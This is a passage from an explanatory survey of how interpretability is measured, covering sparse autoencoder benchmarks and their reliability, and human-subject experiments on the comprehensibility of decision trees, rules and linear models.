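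A milder form of the problem occurs in practice. Every pig is a mammal, so a faithful description of a passage about pigs would include both the "pig" and "mammal" features. An autoencoder can activate one feature instead of two by learning "pig" and "mammal except pig". Someone who used the second feature to find passages about mammals would miss those about pigs. Similarly, a feature for words that start with "S" might be active on most of them but seem to fail arbitrarily on some, because other features represent those words instead.

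Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven types and evaluated them on eight measures to test whether better scores on the usual proxy bring better results elsewhere. Some of the measures resemble practical uses, such as making a model forget dangerous biology without losing other knowledge. Gains on the proxy did not reliably bring gains on the other measures. The Matryoshka type, which learns general and specific features together, rebuilt x less accurately than two other types with the same number of active features, but it did best on five of the eight measures in the usual range of sparsity.

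No level of sparsity was best for everything, either. Having fewer active features often made each one easier to describe, but having more made the reconstruction more accurate and reduced the problem with pigs and mammals. The researchers recommend 50 to 150 active features as a compromise.

Some of the new measures were also unreliable. Chanin, one of SAEBench's creators, audited six of its evaluations in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) and advised against using two. One tests whether switching off a few features can stop a classifier from confusing profession with gender. The other tests whether switching off the features for one category leaves the others intact. With 500 features switched off, both scores fell as the autoencoders trained for longer, even though training should make an autoencoder better.

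Matryoshka autoencoders had done well on both of these measures, which weakens the case that the old proxy misjudged them. Some of that case remains, because they also did well on other measures, including the test for missing pigs, which Chanin did not audit. But small differences on the benchmark mean little. When Chanin compared four similar Matryoshka autoencoders, only 7 of 34 scores reliably distinguished them, and 4 of those 7 measured how well x was rebuilt.

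### Autoencoders on random networks

Another test is whether the scores fall when the network has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. Adebayo and colleagues had used a similar comparison to test saliency maps. A language model then described the autoencoders' features and predicted from the descriptions where they would be active. In many settings, the scores for random networks were close to those for trained ones, although the gap was clearer for the smallest models.

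Features in random networks usually responded to one token or a few, while those in trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. A feature that responds only to the word "bank" is very easy to describe, and it can come from patterns in the text alone, even if the network has learned nothing. Giving every word a new random code each time it appeared removed those patterns, and the scores dropped to about the level of guessing. The score therefore measures how easy a feature is to describe, but not whether it reflects something the network has learned.

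In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay close to its random starting point. Autoencoders with such restrictions scored close to fully trained ones on how easy their features were to describe (0.87 against 0.90), how well single features detected known concepts (0.69 against 0.72), and how precisely people could use the features to edit facts in the model (0.73 against 0.72).

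The same researchers also created artificial data from 3,200 known features, of which about 20 were active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, three of four types of autoencoder accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. But they recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common. The fourth type, which strictly limits the number of active features, recovered 43%.

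Artificial data may be harder or easier than language, but the transformer with 8 active units per layer allows a similar test on real text because its units are known. Korznikov and colleagues trained an autoencoder on one of its layers, giving it the correct total number of features and the correct number of active ones. The autoencoder's features had an average similarity of 0.465 to the vectors that the units add to the network, where 1 is a perfect match. A transcoder, which has the same sparsity but learns to predict the layer's output from its input, reached 0.709.

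## What experiments with people show about size as a measure

Sparse autoencoders can score well even on random networks, so a better score does not necessarily mean better understanding. For trees, rules and small linear models, researchers can check a measure more directly by giving people models of different sizes and timing them, marking their answers or asking for their opinion. People usually work faster with smaller models, but in some studies they preferred the larger model. In one series of experiments, people who could see a model's workings were often worse at correcting its largest mistakes.

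### Trees with 3 to 11 leaves

In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (2016), Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues studied trees that sort animals into classes such as mammals, birds and fish. They chose animals because everybody in the survey knew enough about them. The trees had 3 to 11 leaves, depths of 2 to 7, and two to four branches at each split.

The survey had 98 questions in six tasks. In four of the tasks, people had to use a tree:

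- They classified an animal from a table of its features.
- They worked out which of an animal's features would have to change for the tree to put it in a different class.
- They checked whether a tree agreed with a statement about a class, such as amphibians.
- They searched a tree for an unusual property within a class, such as being unable to fly among birds.

In the other two tasks, respondents rated 11 trees on a five-point scale from very easy to very difficult to understand, and compared trees side by side. The 69 respondents were students, data-mining researchers and other computer specialists, but 17 of them completed only the first task.

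The table shows how closely several measures tracked the average ratings of the 11 trees. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

| Measure | Correlation with rated difficulty |
|---|---|
| Number of leaves | 0.97 |
| Branches at every split on the way to a leaf, added up over all leaves | 0.90 |
| Number of nodes | 0.88 |
| Depths of all leaves, added up | 0.74 |
| Depth of the tree | 0.57 |
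| Branches per split | 0.17 |

The correlations for leaves and nodes differ because some trees had more than two branches per split. A tree with 9 leaves has 17 nodes if each split has two branches, but only 13 if each has three. The tree with three branches per split should be easier to understand if node count is a good measure. When people compared two such trees, 42% saw little or no difference, and the rest were evenly divided over which was easier.

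The correlation of 0.97 is good evidence for using the number of leaves as a measure for small trees. But it describes average ratings, and individual ratings often differed from the average by up to a point. No tree had an average rating as high as "difficult", so the result may not hold for a tree with 60 leaves. The smaller trees also made fewer distinctions, since a tree with 3 leaves can separate at most three groups of animals and the data contained seven classes. With only 11 trees, the correlation of 0.57 for depth could be due to chance.

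Presentation mattered about as much as size. On a scale where 0 meant no difference and 3 meant that one tree was much easier to understand, a tree with 4 leaves had an average advantage of 1.92 over one with 10. A tree drawn as a diagram had an advantage of 2.31 over one in plain text, and meaningful names for features and classes gave an advantage of 1.54. The number of leaves does not reflect either difference in presentation.

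### Why the depth of a tree can matter so little

The depth of the deepest leaf people had to reach to answer a question slowed them down most. When this depth increased in the classification task, people took significantly longer in 13 of 18 comparisons and rated the question as significantly harder in 16 of 18. Their accuracy did not change, probably because the task was so easy that 98% of all answers were right.

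The depth of the whole tree is different, because most questions don't involve the longest path. Suppose the lender adds ten more warning signs to the three-sign tree, each tested only if all the earlier ones are absent. The depth rises from 3 to 13, but a loan officer handling an application with a missed payment still reads only one split to reach "reject".

Depth also gives little information about the whole tree once the number of leaves is fixed, because making some paths longer makes others shorter. Piltaver and colleagues compared two trees with 9 leaves and three branches per split, one of depth 2 and the other of depth 4. Every leaf in the first tree is two splits from the root, while the second has three leaves four splits away and two leaves only one split away. People saw almost no difference overall, with an average preference of 0.15 on the same scale. This result comes from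 only one pair of trees, and the researchers did not analyse depth further, partly because few of their trees differed only in depth.

The researchers recommend putting the most common and most important cases near the top of a tree. Putting common cases there lowers the average path length, so the results favour that measure over depth when people use a tree for one case at a time. Weighting each leaf by the number of animals that reached it also raised the correlation of the branch-counting measure from 0.90 to 0.94. They did not report a correlation for average path length.

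Searching for an unusual property required people to look through most of the tree, and the number of leaves mattered more in this task than in the others. Experience also helped most in this task. The data-mining researchers got 89% of the answers right and the students 64%, although the two groups did equally well at checking statements. A tree size that suits experts may therefore be too large for beginners, depending on the task.

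### Tables, rules and newly defined terms

The form of a model matters as well as its size. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared trees and rules with decision tables, which list combinations of conditions and the prediction for each. Business students with no experience of these formats classified cases, checked statements and judged whether two models were equivalent. They did best with tables in which every case matched exactly one entry.

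Larger models led to more mistakes, slower answers and less confidence, although Fürnkranz and colleagues note that the relationship was weaker in parts of the study. They also point out that the students' knowledge of the subject is unknown, so unfamiliarity might explain some of their difficulty with larger models.

A model can be larger in several ways. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, tried to separate these using sets of if-then rules about imaginary aliens. One version of the rules recommended food and the other medicine. Participants could not answer from prior knowledge because the aliens' tastes and illnesses were invented. They worked out a recommendation, checked a suggested one, or decided whether changing one fact about the alien would change whether the suggestion was correct.

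The researchers varied the number of rules from 2 to 10 and the number of terms in each conclusion from 2 to 5. They also varied how often the conditions that applied to the alien appeared in the rules, and how many new concepts the model introduced. A new concept is a combination of conditions that the rules can use as a unit. For example, the lender could define "overstretched" as having high debts and a new job, then write the rule "if overstretched, reject". The table shows the estimated increase in response time.

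| Addition to the model | Medicine | Food |
|---|---|---|
| One new concept | 6.0 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| One term in each conclusion | 2.4 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| One rule | 1.2 seconds | 1.0 seconds |
| One repetition of a relevant condition | 1.9 seconds | 0.9 seconds |

Going from one new concept to five added about 24 seconds, while going from 2 rules to 10 added 8 or 9. The effect of new concepts was statistically significant in both versions, and the effect of repetition was significant in neither. The effects of rules and terms were significant in only one version, which was food according to the paper's text but medicine according to its results table. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, had already found that extra lines and new concepts slowed people much more than repetition did.

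Some rule learners penalise overlap between rules, which has much the same effect as limiting repetition. Lage and colleagues suggest that these learners focus on length and new concepts instead.

People also took 13 seconds longer for medicine and 8 seconds longer for food when a concept was defined separately than when the combination was written out within the rule. The researchers had predicted the opposite in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), their longer report on this work. A separate definition shortens the rules that use it, so a measure that counts only the conditions in those rules would give the slower version a better score. Readers may have been slower because they had to look for the definition elsewhere on the screen. Familiar concepts might not cause this delay, since a doctor does not have to look up "hypertension".

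Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people online but analysed the answers of only 367, mainly because the others failed the practice questions. The results therefore describe people fairly comfortable with logical rules. The researchers asked participants to put accuracy before speed, which may be why none of the additions significantly affected accuracy. Slack and colleagues, by contrast, found that people made more mistakes with trees that required more operations.

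### People who preferred longer models

In 1993, Igor Kononenko reported that medical experts had rejected a tree learner's rules because the rules were too short. The experts preferred explanations from a naive Bayes classifier, which showed them all the evidence by giving every feature a weight for or against the prediction. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a related finding by Gamberger and Lavrač, that medical experts found rules more plausible when the researchers added "supporting factors", which are features that the rule does not use but that differ strongly between the classes. These additions make an explanation longer without changing any prediction.

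In 2011, Allahyari and Lavesson asked students to compare models produced by several tree and rule learners. Piltaver and colleagues later gave the number of students as 50, while Fürnkranz and colleagues gave it as 100. The students found the larger models easier to understand for data about labour contracts, a subject they probably knew something about. They preferred the smaller models for data about prescribing contact lenses, which was less familiar.

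Fürnkranz and colleagues studied rules about mushrooms, the quality of life in cities, traffic accidents and films. They collected 2,958 judgments from 390 people in five experiments. In the main experiment on length, 258 people made 1,002 of these judgments by choosing the more plausible rule in a pair. Most pairs had a short rule and a long rule that applied to a similar number of cases.

The mushroom data show how different two such rules can look. One rule classifies a mushroom as poisonous if it smells foul, and another if it has a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruises, one ring and a silky stalk above the ring. The first rule applies to 2,160 mushrooms in the data and the second to 2,192, and all of them are poisonous.

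The table shows how rule length relates to people's preferences. A positive number means that people tended to prefer longer rules, and 0 means no relationship.

| Subject | Main experiment | After a test on the meaning of "and" |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Cities | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Traffic accidents | 0.05 | – |
| Films | −0.01 | – |

The preference for longer rules was statistically significant for mushrooms and cities. No subject showed a significant preference for shorter ones.

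Some people may have misunderstood "and". An invitation to "friends and colleagues" normally includes people who are only one or the other, so a rule with more conditions might seem to cover more cases. In a second experiment, the researchers added test questions that people could answer correctly only if they understood that all the conditions had to hold. The preference disappeared for cities but not for mushrooms. However, 31% of people failed the new test for cities and 44% failed the one for mushrooms, compared with 11% and 13% for the original tests, so the people who passed may have differed from the first group in other ways.

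Fürnkranz and colleagues also connect the preference for longer rules to the conjunction fallacy. In Tversky and Kahneman's example, 85% of people thought that a wowho had been a politically active student was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Preferring a longer rule need not be the same mistake, because an extra condition can only reduce the number of mushrooms a rule covers, but the remaining ones may be more likely to be poisonous.

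In a third experiment, people saw how many films each rule applied to and how often it was right. They preferred rules with a higher success rate but paid no attention to the number of films. In one pair, a rule about English-language films was right for 518 of 995 films, or 52%. A longer rule, about English-language films released in 2010, was right for 29 of 55, or 53%. The difference is negligible, and the second figure is much less reliable because it comes from few films. Long rules often have high success rates on small groups, so showing these rates may lead people to favour long rules on weak evidence.

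### Whether the studies conflict

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things. Piltaver, Huysmans and Lage mostly measured how well people could use a model, while Fürnkranz asked which rule people found more believable. A person can quickly apply the rule about foul smells and still doubt that one sign is enough to justify its conclusion. Extra conditions can therefore make a model less comprehensible but more plausible.

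This does not resolve every conflict. Piltaver's respondents judged how easy models about animals were to understand, and Allahyari and Lavesson's students did the same for models about labour contracts. Both groups knew something about the subject, yet they gave opposite answers about size. One possible reason is that the labour contract models came from different learning algorithms, so they differed in form and content as well as size, while the animal trees were more alike. Piltaver's respondents had also answered dozens of questions with the trees before rating them, so they knew from experience how much work a large tree could be.

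Prior knowledge may also affect what people expect to see in a model. Someone who knows about labour contracts may find it odd if a model leaves out wages, and a larger model is more likely to include them. Researchers did not test this possibility with the animal trees. To separate these explanations, they could ask one group of people to use a set of models and then judge them.

The experiments on use are more relevant to a lender whose officers apply a decision tree all day, and they support keeping the tree small. If the officers refuse to use the tree because it seems too simple, the lender could show supporting factors next to it instead of adding splits. But information that makes a rule more convincing without affecting its predictions could also make a bad rule more convincing.

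### Using response times to choose a tree

Instead of deciding in advance which proxy to use, researchers can search for a model that people find quick to follow. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, did this in three steps:

1. They trained a large collection of different trees on the same data and required a minimum accuracy.
2. They gave people one of the trees and measured how long they took to work out its predictions for eight cases.
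3. A program used the results so far to estimate how quickly people would respond with the remaining trees, and chose a promising one for the next test.

They repeated the last two steps until people had tried ten trees.

Before involving people, the researchers compared four proxies on their collections of trees: the number of nodes, the number of features in the whole tree, the average path length, and the average number of different features on a path. The best tree by one proxy could rank far down by another. Simulations also showed that measuring the right proxy on a small sample of cases could give a better choice than measuring the wrong one accurately, which supports testing models on people even if the results are noisy.

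In the tests with people, average response times fell as the search went on. For the mushroom data, the search ended with the tree that had the fewest nodes and the shortest paths. For the census data, where the task was to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, it ended with the tree that used the fewest features. The program had no access to any of the four proxies. Practice probably does not explain the faster responses, since one person who took the same quiz ten times became only about 2 seconds faster.

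These results are suggestive at best. Only 9 people took the mushroom tests and 7 the census tests, all of them machine learning researchers, and the differences were not statistically significant. The display may also have favoured trees with few features, because it listed values only for the features in the tree, so people had a shorter list to search.

Such tests are expensive because they need many participants. In an online pilot, 33 participants took 31.6 seconds on average with a tree that had medium-length paths, and 24 participants took 30.9 seconds with one that had long paths. Times varied too much between people to tell which tree was faster to use.

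### Two features or eight

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues studied linear models that predict apartment prices in New York. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. In the first three, most participants saw one of four versions of the model, which had either two or eight features and either visible or hidden weights. The two-feature model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

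Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, including those that the smaller model ignored. For ordinary apartments, the researchers used only cases where both models' predictions matched when rounded to the nearest $100,000. Any difference in people's behaviour therefore came from what they saw of the model rather than from the quality of its predictions.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw two weights guessed the model's predictions best, and those who saw eight did worst, behind even people who saw none. The researchers had not predicted that people who saw eight weights would do worst, but it happened again when they repeated the experiment with 750 people and lower apartment prices. A small number of features helped people predict what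 the model would do, but only if they could see the weights.

Understanding the model better did not make people rely on it more. Their estimates were about as far from its predictions when it had two visible weights as when it had eight hidden ones, although in the first experiment people who saw the two weights said they were slightly more confident in the model. On ordinary apartments, people with a model estimated prices more accurately than people without one, but they would have done even better by copying its predictions.

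The distance between an estimate and the prediction can be misleading, because someone may have agreed with the model before seeing it. In the third experiment, 1,000 people therefore estimated every price before they learned that there was a model, and revised their estimates afterwards. The researchers calculated

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

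If a person first estimates $1 million, the model predicts $1.4 million and the person changes the estimate to $1.2 million, the weight of advice is 0.5. Again, the weight of advice did not differ significantly between the model with two visible weights and the one with eight hidden weights.

A pilot for this experiment suggested another benefit of the small visible model. People gave their own estimate for each apartment before seeing the model's prediction for it, and those who had seen the two weights were already closer to the prediction. They had probably learned the prices per bathroom and per square foot from earlier apartments. People may be able to use part of what they learned from a good model even when they don't have it in front of them.

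### Large mistakes that people failed to correct

The first two experiments ended with two unusual apartments. The more extreme one had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the two extra bathrooms raised its prediction by $700,000. People who saw the model's weights gave estimates closer to this excessive price than people who did not. For the other apartment, which had two bathrooms, the difference was not significant in either experiment.

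In the third experiment, where people had first made their own estimates, seeing the weights no longer made them worse at correcting the model. The researchers suggested two reasons for the earlier results. The weights may have distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. People who understood the model had also just correctly guessed its high prediction, which may have influenced their own estimate.

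The fourth experiment, with 800 people and only the two-feature model, tested the first reason. Participants no longer had to guess the model's prediction, which removed that influence. Half of them saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among those who saw no warning, seeing the model's weights again made people worse at correcting the model. Those who saw the warning corrected it more, and seeing the weights made no significant difference.

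The mistake therefore does not depend on guessing the model's prediction first. But the evidence that the weights distracted people is indirect, because the warning told them exactly what to look for and might have helped whatever the cause. The number of features does not seem to have been the main problem, since the effect appeared with a model with only two.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that developers warn users about unusual cases, ask users for their own estimate first, or hide the weights until users want to see them. The warning would require a second program to recognise unusual cases, whereas in the experiment the researchers already knew which apartments were unusual.

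Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, tested how well people could anticipate a model's output and identify its most important feature, using models from two areas of public policy. People understood black boxes about as well as models that researchers usually consider interpretable, and extra information about a model sometimes seemed to confuse them.

These findings weaken the case for showing a model's weights to every user, but not the case for having weights that somebody can read. Poursabzi-Sangdeh's participants were members of the public pricing one apartment after another, while the researchers had time to study the model. They designed the unusual apartments after seeing from its weights that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. A developer could find the same fault before anyone used the model.
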